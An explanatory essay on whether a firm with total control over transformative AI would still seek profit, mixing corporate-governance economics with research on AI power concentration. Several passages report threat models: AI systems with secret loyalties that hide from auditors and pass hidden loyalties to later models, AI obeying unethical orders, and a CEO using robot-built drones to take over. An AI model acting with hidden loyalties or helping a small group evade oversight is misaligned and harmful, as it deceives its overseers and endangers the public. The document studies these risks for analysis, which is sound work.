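# Would a firm with total control over transformative AI still seek profit?

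## What it would mean for one firm to control transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, by doing most of the work that people now do for pay. Several companies are trying to build it, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers wrote at length about the possibility that one of them, or the few people who run it, could gain sole control of it. Outsiders predict what firms will do largely by assuming that firms seek profit, and taxes, contracts and competition law rely on the same assumption. If nobody could overrule a firm, no outside pressure would make it seek profit. No company is in this position today, so claims about how one would behave are inferences from companies that others can still overrule.

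Profit is a firm's revenue minus its costs, and it belongs to the firm's owners. The people in charge act on the profit motive whenever they choose something because it raises profit. They may want profit for its own sake or for what it buys, or they may care little about it and pursue it because others insist. An executive with no interest in money still has to meet payroll, match a rival's prices and keep investors willing to put in more money.

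A firm's rivals, investors, customers, workers and suppliers, and the state, act as outside checks on it to the extent that they can make it change course. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back four days later, and most of the directors behind the firing left. Workers and investors had power over the firm, but they used it to support the chief executive against the board that was meant to oversee him. Suppliers also have power, because most AI developers depend on chips and computing capacity from companies they do not own. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese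 manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

A firm has no wishes of its own. Its owners expect a return, its charter may state a wider purpose, and its executives, who make the daily decisions, have aims that need not match either. An invented company, Firm A, shows how much these aims can differ. Firm A makes a profit of $400 billion a year, about a third of 1% of world output. That is very large but not absurd; no company today earns as much as 1%, according to *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a long overview from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Firm A and its AI systems follow the orders of ten executives, its executive group, who own 2% of the shares but hold most of the votes. This is possible because a share carries both a claim on profit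 (cash-flow rights) and a say in decisions (voting rights), and a company can give some shares more votes than others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with a similar structure. Its founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, Stokel-Walker reports, although an independent trust can appoint most of the directors.

The ten receive $8 billion of Firm A's yearly profit between them. Suppose they want the firm to spend $40 billion a year on a space programme that will never earn anything. As shareholders they lose $800 million a year, or $80 million each if they hold equal stakes, while the other owners lose $39.2 billion. Any of the ten who values the programme at more than $80 million a year comes out ahead. Economists call gains that those in charge do not share with the other owners "private benefits of control". Whether the ten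 could do this depends on who can still stop them.

### Three degrees of control

Stead and Hobbs, borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, define power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". On this definition, a firm's control grows as the number of people whose resistance still matters falls. Market share is a poor guide to this kind of control. The answer to whether the firm would still seek profit differs at three points as its control grows.

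At the lowest level of control, Firm A merely leads its rivals. Its AI is the best by a few months, and other companies sell something nearly as good. If Firm A spends $40 billion a year on rockets, a rival of similar size can spend the same amount on chips and research, and within a year or two Firm A may no longer lead. Customers can leave as soon as its product falls behind. Investors will cover losses for a while, but only because they expect profit later. So a leading firm seeks profit almost whatever its executives privately want, because it needs profit, or the promise of it, to pay for staying ahead.

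If Firm A's rivals disappear but the law still applies, Firm A is a monopolist. It can raise its prices, and it no longer risks losing its position by pursuing the space programme. But the ten are still subject to courts, tax collectors and a competition authority that could break up the firm. The other shareholders cannot outvote them but can sell their shares or sue. Profit remains the ordinary aim, though the executives can give up some of it for things they prefer. How much they can give up depends on how strongly the other shareholders and the state resist.

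A firm has total control over transformative AI if it alone decides how anyone uses the most capable AI and no outsider, including the state, can overrule it. The other owners' 98% claim on the $400 billion is a legal right, so it is worth only what a court can enforce. If no court can enforce anything against Firm A, those owners get what the ten choose to give them. The ten might still run the firm for profit, out of habit, out of a sense of duty to the shareholders, or because they want money to buy things from people outside the firm. But these are their own motives, and they could change. Whether the firm seeks profit then depends on what the ten want and whether money still helps them get it.

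The boundaries are less clear in practice. A monopolist whose government relies on it for policing and defence is still formally subject to the law, but the government may hesitate to enforce it. Much of the writing on how a company might gain total control is about intermediate cases like this.

### How a lead could turn into total control

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about the pace of AI progress, briefly describes how one company could pull ahead. The leading AI companies have been close in ability, but a short lead in time could become a large lead in ability. This would happen around what Cotra calls AI research parity, roughly the point at which AI systems match people at AI research. From then on, better AI would speed up the development of still better AI.

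For example, suppose the leading firm is three months ahead of its nearest rival when AI makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the rival reaches the same threshold three months later, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old rate, so the rival is two and a half years behind. This can happen even if the rival makes no mistakes and the leader does nothing underhand. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the rival would be six months behind, a gap that companies often close. Cotra also points out that the dynamics depend heavily on how fast AI improves once it is improving itself, and nobody knows how fast that will be.

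Other forces could reduce the number of competing firms even without a dramatic speed-up. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. It compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry with huge fixed costs where serving one more customer costs little. Governments might also merge rival projects on security grounds. The leading firm could then protect its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for rules that hold them back. 80,000 Hours lists forces that could keep more firms in competition. The feedback loop might never start, or might die down and let other firms catch up. Progress might come to depend less on giant training runs and more on the computing power a model uses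 while answering, which more companies could afford. Strong commercial competition would also keep putting better models in the hands of ordinary customers.

Even a firm far ahead of its rivals depends on its own people. Large projects have always needed many workers, and leaders have had to persuade them that the work was at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Executives also need boards and senior colleagues. If AI systems do the work, leaders need all these people less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions in general, including companies and states, have served human interests partly because they could not function without human workers, and that this reason weakens as machines replace them. No one has to plan this, since each replacement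 can make sense as a way to cut costs.

The Forethought study includes a short scenario set inside an AI company. The company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits beyond the law, but management rejects them, saying they would hurt productivity. Later the system carries out an unethical but legal order that a human engineer might have refused. The OpenAI employees who revolted in 2023 had leverage because the company could not run without them. A workforce of such AI systems would have no such leverage, and it would be trained to follow any legal order.

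Forethought names three risk factors that would let a small group use such systems to take power. Below, calling a system "loyal" to someone means that it follows their orders because of its training, not that it feels loyalty.

- **Singular loyalty.** Developers openly build an AI workforce to obey one leader or a small group, so that no one in the chain of command can refuse.
- **Secret loyalty.** A system appears to serve its users or an institution while it works for someone else, as a human spy would. A chief executive is the likeliest person to arrange this.
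- **Exclusive access.** Only a few people can use the strongest systems for designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading the public or breaking into computers.

They reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI engineers obey without question can order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which can pass it on to the one after. If the firm's AI is far ahead, outside auditors will have weaker tools and may not find the loyalty. An army or a ministry could then buy the compromised models. According to the study, all this requires AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. By then, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Planting it in a prominent system would have taken so much skilled work that colleagues would probably have noticed.

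The state is the last outside check on the firm, and the firm could weaken it in more than one way. In Cotra's account, if criminals and foreign armies use AI, police and soldiers need AI to protect the public from them. If one company's systems far outclass the rest, they need that company's, and the government then has to rely on the firm's own AI for protection against the firm. The Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* cites a report that Western governments already rely more and more on private AI firms for strategic and security capabilities. Governments also depend on private arms makers, yet still tell them what to do. Cotra's scenario differs because there would be no second supplier and the product itself could act on the company's orders.

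The firm could also sell nothing to the state. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with sole use of a vast superhuman workforce could develop weapons that threaten even the US military. Forethought describes a similar scenario, in which a company automates its own research, then other office work, then physical work, and replaces all its employees. It takes in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment and builds factories and general-purpose robots across the country. When the government moves to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build swarms of tiny drones and uses them against military and political leaders. Until that last step, the company is an ordinary, very profitable monopolist subject to the law, and its profits pay for the factories that later make the law unenforceable.

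This also seems the easiest part of the route to interrupt. Officials can see factories, power stations and chip plants being built. According to the study, any private army today would be noticed long before it could challenge a national one, and the study's scenario relies on automation to make the build-up both fast and quiet. If the firm still bought its chips from TSMC, that company or a foreign government could cut it off. Control of one country would also not amount to control everywhere, though *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a shorter post about the study, suggests that someone who wanted the whole world might do best to start with the United States or whichever country led in AI.

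### How likely this is

A few people have given numerical estimates of the danger. All of these estimates are judgments, because there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate a rate.

The most detailed set of estimates is in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which a pseudonymous author published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This figure assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century, and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Doubting either assumption should lower the estimate. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company make up about 8 of the 23 percentage points. Most of the rest involve a head of government,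 and in one of the two largest routes, a democratic leader joins forces with the leading AI company. nonplus describes the ranges as wide, and as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates.

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025) reports guesses by members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, of the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. The guesses ran from 2% to 20%, assuming that AI systems do not themselves take over, and members thought the chance was higher if small groups are counted as well as individuals. The accompanying story makes the stronger assumptions that alignment succeeds, that outsiders cannot reliably tell what aims an AI system has, that one company holds a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. The AI Futures Project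 sees a tension between the first two, since people who cannot inspect an AI system's aims will find it hard to know that they have instilled the right ones. A would-be dictator has the same difficulty, because an AI that is loyal to him and one that is using him look alike from the outside.

Neither estimate measures exactly what Firm A would need. A company that governments had come to depend on, and whose executives never tried to rule anyone, might escape the law without being counted in either estimate. And a firm whose executive shares power with a president does not have total control, because someone can still overrule it. The estimates mainly suggest that informed people take the possibility seriously, though their figures differ by a factor of ten.

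The main reason for doubt is the government. nonplus keeps the figure for company leaders low because a company's own state can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The AI Futures Project agrees that a suitably concerned government should be able to keep insiders from making AI systems loyal to themselves, and expects this to be considerably easier than preventing misalignment. Some readers doubted the scenario on other grounds. One argued, in a reply to the essay on the online forum LessWrong, that subtle manipulation of public opinion would multiply a chief executive's odds by at most ten, and that the starting odds were too small for this to make success likely, but called this a low-confidence guess.

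How reassuring government oversight is depends on whether and when the government examines what the company is doing. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. This is evidence about whether the government is willing to oversee the companies, rather than whether it is able to. An unwilling government can change its mind as long as it still has an army that does not run on the company's software. Cotra would rather not rely on the government changing its mind and proposes legal duties for the companies.

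For now, the companies also check one another. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years, and as of late 2026 none of them has clearly pulled ahead. They are at the lowest of the three degrees, since each has rivals that can take its customers. The AI Futures Project thinks any single group would find it harder to act against government and civil society while several developers stay that close. However, public comparisons mostly cover released models. Developers use new models internally for months before selling them, and according to Forethought, no rule in April 2025 required them to disclose what those models could do. One company could therefore gain a lead some time before its rivals or the government knew about it.

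## Why firms pursue profit, and what happens when the pressure eases

Companies seek profit for several reasons, and total control would affect each reason differently. Rivals drive loss-making firms out of business. Directors have a legal and customary duty to serve shareholders, and investors can replace managers who disappoint them. Executives also tend to own some shares, so they gain a little when profit rises.

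### Survival among rivals

Economists can explain profit-seeking without assuming that anyone wants profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared competition between firms to natural selection. Only firms that take in more than they spend survive, whatever the people running them intended. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later on.

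A firm can survive without maximising profit, as long as it makes some profit and does better than its actual rivals. Alchian points out that the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. The pressure on Firm A therefore depends on how good its rivals are. It can waste far more if they are years behind than if they are months behind. If it has no rivals, selection between firms stops. Firm A must still get the chips, power and materials it uses, but it no longer has to get them more cheaply than anyone else. It has enough resources to survive whatever it pursues, so the conditions for survival no longer predict what it will pursue.

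Selection works on results, so a firm's success is weak evidence about what its executives want. A company that won the race to transformative AI would have been good at raising money and selling products. Its executives might have wanted profit, or they might have needed a profitable company to get something else. Success isn't strong evidence of good judgement either. Alchian borrows a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have again won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing through luck alone.

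Alchian also argues that "maximise profit" is not a usable instruction when the future is uncertain. One project may have a higher average return than another but a wider spread of outcomes. Neither is the profit-maximising choice, so picking one depends on how much risk the executives like. Competition later eliminates firms whose taste for risk was poorly suited to the conditions. A firm with total control would face no such competition, so even executives who sincerely wanted profit would be following their own taste for risk.

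Firm A would probably still seek some profit even without rivals, because its managers would have spent their careers working with sales targets, bonuses and quarterly accounts, and habits formed that way change slowly.

### The duty to shareholders

Many directors also believe they owe profit to the owners. The best-known case for this is *A Friedman doctrine* (Friedman, 1970), in which the economist Milton Friedman describes an executive as an employee of the shareholders, who should run the business as they wish. That generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Friedman argues that an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the revenue, although nobody elected him to do either. He allows for owners with other aims, such as people who set up a hospital to treat patients. So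 in his account the executive's duty is to do what the owners want, and it leads to profit only because most owners want money.

Friedman doubted that executives could get away with much anyway, because shareholders would fire them and customers and employees would go elsewhere. He also limited the duty to firms that stay within the "rules of the game", meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud. None of this holds for a firm with total control, so his defence of profit-seeking does not cover Firm A, though the ten may still have a moral obligation to Firm A's investors. His complaint about unelected officials fits the ten better than it fitted any executive of 1970. If they spend $40 billion a year on rockets or on curing malaria, they are making decisions on the scale of a government's budget without answering to voters.

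The legal duty to pursue profit is weaker than many people think. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) discusses the business judgment rule, under which American courts mostly leave business decisions to directors. The rule protects boards from most lawsuits unless directors enrich themselves or say outright that they are not maximising the company's value. When the drug company Turing raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold, its chief executive, Martin Shkreli, said Delaware law obliged him to do everything he could for shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, and that he could have kept the old price without fear of a shareholder suit.

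Courts let directors give up a good deal of profit if they can offer a business reason. They forbid directors from taking shareholders' money for themselves, but total control would remove that protection. The belief that executives owe shareholders a profit could outlast that protection, because it never depended much on enforcement. Hart and Zingales suspect that this belief, which they consider mistaken, still pushes boards towards profit.

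Hart and Zingales's larger disagreement with Friedman is about what owners want. Shareholders are ordinary people who care about other things as well as money. If someone would spend $100 of her own to prevent $120 of pollution, it is odd to assume that she wants a company she partly owns to do the opposite. Friedman would answer that the company should earn the money and let her give it away. Hart and Zingales accept this for charity, where her donation does as much good as the company's, but not where the profit and the harm come from the same act. If Walmart sells high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings, its shareholders may not be able to undo the damage by donating their dividends to gun control, and it may be more efficient not to sell the magazines.

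Hart and Zingales model a company that can earn $150 while causing $60 of pollution damage to other people, or earn $100 and cause none. The clean option is better for society by $10, since $150 minus $60 is $90. Each shareholder gives the damage a weight between 0 (indifference) and 1 (as bad as losing the money), and votes for the clean option if $100 is more than $150 minus that weight times $60. This requires a weight above five-sixths. If most shareholders care that much, a company that maximises profit is not doing what its owners want. Hart and Zingales therefore recommend that shareholders vote on the broad lines of company policy. They concede that ethical aims are hard to measure and that managers could use them as cover for serving themselves. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, describes a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues,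 with some investors asking for steps that may lower a company's market value.

In Firm A such votes would change little, because the ten hold most of them. The other shareholders could no more make the firm avoid harm than make it pay dividends. But the model also assumes that people weigh a harm only when they feel responsible for the decision, which a small investor in a huge company hardly ever does. The ten decide everything, so they could not tell themselves that someone else made the choice. Firm A might therefore behave better than a company with a million shareholders if the ten put a high weight on harm to outsiders, but no shareholder vote could correct them if they put none on it.

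### Investors and takeovers

The threat of losing their jobs in a takeover gives managers a reason to keep profit up, even if they feel no duty to investors. When managers run a company badly, its share price falls, and an outsider can buy up the shares, replace the managers and gain when the price recovers.

Hart and Zingales show that takeovers can push a company towards profit even when most of its owners would accept less. If the board of the company that could earn $150 dirty or $100 clean is expected to choose clean, its shares are worth $100 in total. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 and warns that if he wins, he will buy out the remaining owners for less. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will almost certainly not change the result, so she sells. The bidder switches to the dirty method and makes $30. Nobody profits from the opposite move, since it would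 mean paying $150 for a company that then earns $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They add that court rulings and company defences have made such bids very hard in the United States. Hostile takeovers are now rare, and investors who want a change of course usually have to win a shareholder vote.

Even before Firm A has a monopoly, let alone total control, no bidder or campaigning investor can remove its executives, because they hold most of the votes. Investors can still refuse to put in new money. That is a serious threat to a company that needs outside capital to buy chips, but much less of one to a company making $400 billion of profit a year. Under total control, that threat would disappear, along with the other shareholders' ability to sue.

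### The executives' own shares

Executives of large firms usually own only a small part of the company. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, cite a sample of large American public companies in which 90% of chief executives held less than 5% of the shares. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling explain that a manager who owns the whole company pays the full cost of any luxury he buys with its money, but pays less of that cost as he sells shares to others.

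In a simple version, the executives together hold a share *s* of profit and are considering a project that would reduce profit by *C*. The project is worth *B* to them personally, in money terms, and nothing to the other owners. If nobody can punish them, they go ahead when *B* is greater than *s* × *C*, their share of the lost profit. The owners as a whole, including the executives, gain only if *B* is greater than *C*. When *B* is between *s* × *C* and *C*, the executives gain and the owners as a group lose.

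Suppose Firm A's ten executives favour a project that costs $10 billion of profit. With their 2% of the shares they pay $200 million of this between them, or $20 million each, and the other owners pay $9.8 billion. Each of the ten receives $800 million a year from Firm A's profit, so the project costs them one-fortieth of that income. They will approve it if it is worth more than $200 million to them, even though the owners together lose unless it is worth more than $10 billion. A larger stake would make them more careful:

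| The executives' combined stake | Cost to the executives | Cost to the other owners |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 million | $9.8 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 100% | $10 billion | nothing |

Outside checks add the risk of a lawsuit, a lost market or a break-up by the competition authority. If the project could lead to any of these, the executives also have to count their own expected loss from it, and *B* must exceed *s* × *C* plus that loss. For a company with close rivals, the expected loss can be much larger than *s* × *C*. The ten would lose far more than $200 million if Firm A fell behind and never recovered. Under total control, the expected loss from outside checks is zero.

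It also changes *s*. Once no court protects the other owners' 98%, the ten can keep as much of the profit as they like. If they keep all of it, a $10 billion project costs them $10 billion that they could have spent on something else, just as it would a sole owner. They would turn down many projects that they would have approved with a 2% stake, because they would no longer be spending other people's money. So while total control may make executives more wasteful in some ways, it could also give them a stronger reason to care about the firm's earnings than any share scheme does today, provided that money still buys things they want. If they kept paying the other shareholders in full, out of duty or habit, their stake would stay at 2% and they would still be tempted to overspend.

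### What managers did when the pressure eased

The model depends on what executives value, which it leaves unspecified. In 1935 the British economist John Hicks suggested that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Later economists more often assumed that managers who were free to choose would expand the company to increase their own importance. A wave of American laws let researchers test both ideas.

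Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed business combination laws. Under these laws, anyone who bought a large block of a company's shares had to wait three to five years before merging it or selling its assets, unless the board had agreed beforehand. Buyers often relied on such sales to repay their loans, so the laws made hostile takeovers harder. A law applied to every company incorporated in the state, wherever its factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one belonging to a Delaware company and the other to a California company, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. Both plants faced the same local economy, but only the Delaware company's managers had gained protection from takeovers. The data included about 224,000 annual plant records from American manufacturing between 1976 and 1995.

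Protected managers paid factory workers about 1% more and office workers about 4% more. They also closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. The yearly rates, roughly 9% for closures and nearly 7% for openings, each fell by about two percentage points. Investment in existing plants and the overall size of the firms did not change significantly. Productivity fell, and the return on capital dropped by about 0.8 percentage points, though this last result weakened when the researchers allowed for plants of different sizes faring differently. The only sign of empire-building was in head offices and other support offices, where employment grew by around a tenth. On the whole, the managers avoided difficult decisions and conflict with their workers, much as Hicks had guessed.

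Giroud and Mueller (2008), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, asked whether competition could discipline managers when the threat of takeover was gone. They studied the same laws using data on nearly 11,000 companies. They measured competition by the sum of the squared market shares in each industry, which equals 1 when a single firm has the whole market. After a law passed, companies' yearly return on assets fell by 0.6 percentage points on average. It fell by only 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth of industries and by 1.5 in the least competitive fifth. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak, and capital spending did not rise. This fits Alchian's account, since managers with strong rivals had little freedom to let profits slip even when they could no longer lose their jobs through a hostile takeover.

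Both studies assume that the laws changed how well protected managers were. Karpoff and Wittry (2013), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, found problems with this assumption. Until a Supreme Court ruling in 1982, 38 states had earlier laws that protected managers even more strongly, so managers were already protected in some of the years treated as unprotected. Many companies also had their own defences, and some had lobbied for the new laws. When Karpoff and Wittry accounted for these factors, business combination laws no longer had a statistically significant effect on four of the seven outcomes they re-examined. This leaves the exact figures in doubt. The general finding that insulated managers let costs rise is still plausible, but it is less secure than the two original studies suggest.

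Even if the original figures are right, they come from a fairly small easing of the pressure on managers. The managers still answered to boards, courts, tax inspectors and customers, and their firms lost about a percentage point of return. Giroud and Mueller also left out the 2.5% of observations with the highest concentration, because industries that seemed to contain one firm were probably classification errors. This removed the cases that would have looked most like Firm A. No comparable study covers managers whom nobody could overrule.

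### What buyers pay for control

The anti-takeover studies show what average managers did with a little more freedom, and we can estimate how much people will pay for that freedom from the price of control. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, studied 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries. Buyers of such blocks often pay more per share than ordinary shares trade for after the sale is announced. Ordinary shareholders will get the same dividends per share, so the difference should reflect what the buyer expects to gain from being in charge. It averaged 14% of the value of the company's equity, with country averages ranging from −4% to 65%. An earlier version, Dyck and Zingales (2002), put Japan at the bottom and Brazil at the top, and attributed negative values to the costs of control, such as having too much of one's wealth in one company or damage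 to one's reputation if it fails.

The 2002 version describes several kinds of private benefit. Some owners enjoy control for its own sake, though Dyck and Zingales doubt that this explains premiums of many millions of dollars. A controlling owner can have the company buy from another of his businesses at a slightly inflated price, or pass on to that business an opportunity he learned of through his position. Outright theft happens but is rare. The benefits were smaller in countries where the law protected small shareholders and where firms faced strong competition. They were also smaller where many people read newspapers and paid their taxes, and these two factors seemed to matter most when Dyck and Zingales tested all the factors together. They point out that a tax inspector who checks a company's true income is also, in effect, checking on behalf of its small shareholders.

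Other methods give lower figures. Breugem and Corvino (2021) studied how large shareholders in Italian companies built up and sold their stakes, and estimated the benefits of control at 2% of the value of the equity. Firm A's executives own 2% of the shares, so control would be worth as much as their shares. At the 14% average, it would be worth seven times as much as their shares.

These prices reflect what a controlling owner can take while courts, newspapers and tax inspectors are still at work. With total control, none of them could stop him, and the gains could be far larger. The studies also suggest that much of what buyers pay for is the chance to make money in other ways, such as by diverting the firm's profit to their own businesses. An owner who does this still wants profit, but not for the other shareholders. This differs from the quiet life that Bertrand and Mullainathan found,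 and from the space programme.

It is therefore uncertain whether executives with total control would be ambitious or idle, but there are reasons to expect more ambition than the anti-takeover studies found. Those studies describe the average manager. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that earlier research, which found that managers with small stakes made worse acquisitions, captured an unusual group, because managers who buy other companies are more likely to be empire-builders. Founders of AI companies who keep voting control are not average managers either. Ambition would also take less effort. The managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied seem to have avoided opening new plants because it meant finding a good project, learning a new business and upsetting colleagues. If AI systems handled all that, a vast project would take the ten hardly more effort than leaving things as they were.

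### Workers who do not resist

AI workers could also remove one limit on how large companies grow. Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer who writes about AI and decision theory, argues this in a short online post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more sales, and two merged monopolies can supply each other at cost instead of adding a profit margin. But people in a company want different things. They hide information, compete for promotion and need supervision, and the resulting costs grow faster than the number of employees. At some size these costs cancel out the advantages of being large, and the company stops growing. If all the workers were AI systems that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, most of these costs would disappear.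 The company could then take over much larger parts of the economy, and Wei Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why one system should not run all of it.

In the discussion below the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that loyal workers would not solve the main problem Shah had seen at large companies. The plan was too large and complicated for anyone to follow. Shah also expected existing laws and institutions to stop companies from becoming too powerful, and so worried more about governments. Wei Dai replied that these institutions exist partly because oversized companies are inefficient today, and that countries that kept the institutions could fall behind countries that did not. Shah granted that conflicting aims probably cause more of the waste than complexity does, but still thought domestic politics would keep companies in check. Wei Dai also cautioned that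 many intellectuals once believed on theoretical grounds that central planning would outperform markets.

In this exchange, Shah worried that the divisions of one enormous firm would no longer face competitors, so nobody could watch companies fail and learn which methods worked. Wei Dai suggested keeping separate accounts for each division and closing those whose losses outweighed their use to the rest of the firm. Under this plan, a firm with total control would still calculate each division's profit to find waste, even if its executives had no interest in making a profit.

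Obedient AI workers would also lack the leverage that OpenAI's employees had in 2023. The managers Bertrand and Mullainathan studied may have paid higher wages to avoid conflict with employees who could make their lives difficult. The ten executives would have no such employees to placate. In *Superintelligence*, quoted in a comment on Wei Dai's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that an AI would have "no disgruntled employees ready to be poached by competitors". The AI workforce would pursue profit with less waste than any company has so far if the executives wanted it to, but it would build rockets just as readily.

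## Whether money stays useful to a firm that can make almost everything

Firm A's ten executives would have little reason to seek more profit if they could already get whatever they wanted. Elon Musk made a general version of this argument in July 2026, when he told *The Economist* that AI and robots would make money irrelevant by 2036. He reasoned that people want money for goods and services, and that machines will produce more of both than anyone can consume. The investor Vinod Khosla agreed, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*.

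Musk was talking about everyone. The argument about a firm with total control is that it would stop seeking profit, because people want profit for what it buys and the firm can already make whatever it wants or order other people to hand it over. This is more plausible for Firm A than for humanity as a whole, because Firm A needs abundance only for itself and no politician can stop it. But people also want profit for other reasons, some things would stay scarce, and the firm's control might be less complete than it looks.

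### Profit as a score and as a debt

Some executives treat profit as a score. A founder with more money than he could ever spend may still want this year's profit to beat last year's, or a rival's. Firm A would have no rivals to beat, and because it would set the price of most of what the world buys, it could raise its profit whenever it liked. Profit would then no longer measure achievement, though some people might still enjoy watching it rise.

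A sense of duty to the other owners could also keep the ten seeking profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company must balance its stockholders' "pecuniary interests" against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Firm A's other shareholders have a claim on $392 billion a year. That money may be useless to the ten, but a retired teacher whose pension fund holds the shares still needs it for rent. The ten could instead give shareholders housing or medical care, and would then need profit only for what Firm A could not supply.

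AI companies also owe money to suppliers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some agreements require minimum payments even if customers buy little, and a missed obligation could trigger defaults elsewhere and cause the company to lose its access to computing. Debts like these force a company to earn money, but creditors could not enforce them against a firm with total control over transformative AI.

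### A ten-gigawatt data centre

Suppose Firm A wants a data centre that draws ten gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. At market prices it would cost $500 billion, or fifteen months of Firm A's profit. The figures below are invented.

| Input | Market price | Could Firm A make it? | Could Firm A seize it under total control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $300 billion | Yes, once it has its own chip plants | Yes |
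| Power stations | $100 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Buildings and cooling | $50 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Copper, fuel and other raw materials | $35 billion | No | Yes |
| Land, with legal title | $10 billion | No | The land, but not a title that others accept |
| The neighbours' willing agreement | $5 billion | No | No |

While Firm A is only slightly ahead of its rivals, it has to buy everything on the list, so it needs either profits or money from investors who expect them. Once its robots can make the chips, power stations and buildings, the cost falls to $50 billion, less than seven weeks' profit. If it can also seize the raw materials and the land, it has to pay only the $5 billion for the neighbours, less than five days' profit.

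Robots that are building a power station cannot build a hospital at the same time, so the ten would have to decide which they wanted more. They could compare the two in robot-hours or computing time, and would need money only to get things from people who could refuse to provide them.

Seizure would also be less attractive than the table suggests. Owners who expect Firm A to take their copper will stop digging new mines, so a firm that wants copper every year may leave them enough to keep mining. Legal title is valuable because other people accept it. Firm A could take a field and rewrite the land register, but the previous owner would still consider it stolen. If the ten care about that, or fear that a court might regain its power, they have a reason to pay.

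Firm A can force the neighbours to keep quiet, but it has to offer them something if it wants their consent. It could offer free electricity instead of cash, but cash would be more convenient because they could spend it on things that Firm A does not make or would not think of offering.

### What stays scarce

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what remains scarce once AI can do every kind of work. It assumes that enough computing power, or "compute", can replace a person at any task, and that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which an economy must expand to keep growing, from accessory work, which it can leave as it is. Energy production, farming and science are probably bottlenecks, while fine dining, crafts and live performance are probably accessory. Restrepo proves that in this model computers eventually take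 on all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the accessory work.

In a simplified form, output then approaches

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the supply of compute, *H* is all human labour measured by the compute it saves, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Suppose human labour is worth 10 units of compute, and the supply of compute grows from 90 units to 990. Output grows tenfold, and all of the increase comes from compute. Labour's share of income falls from 10% to 1%. Workers earn as much as before but no longer benefit from growth, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the compute.

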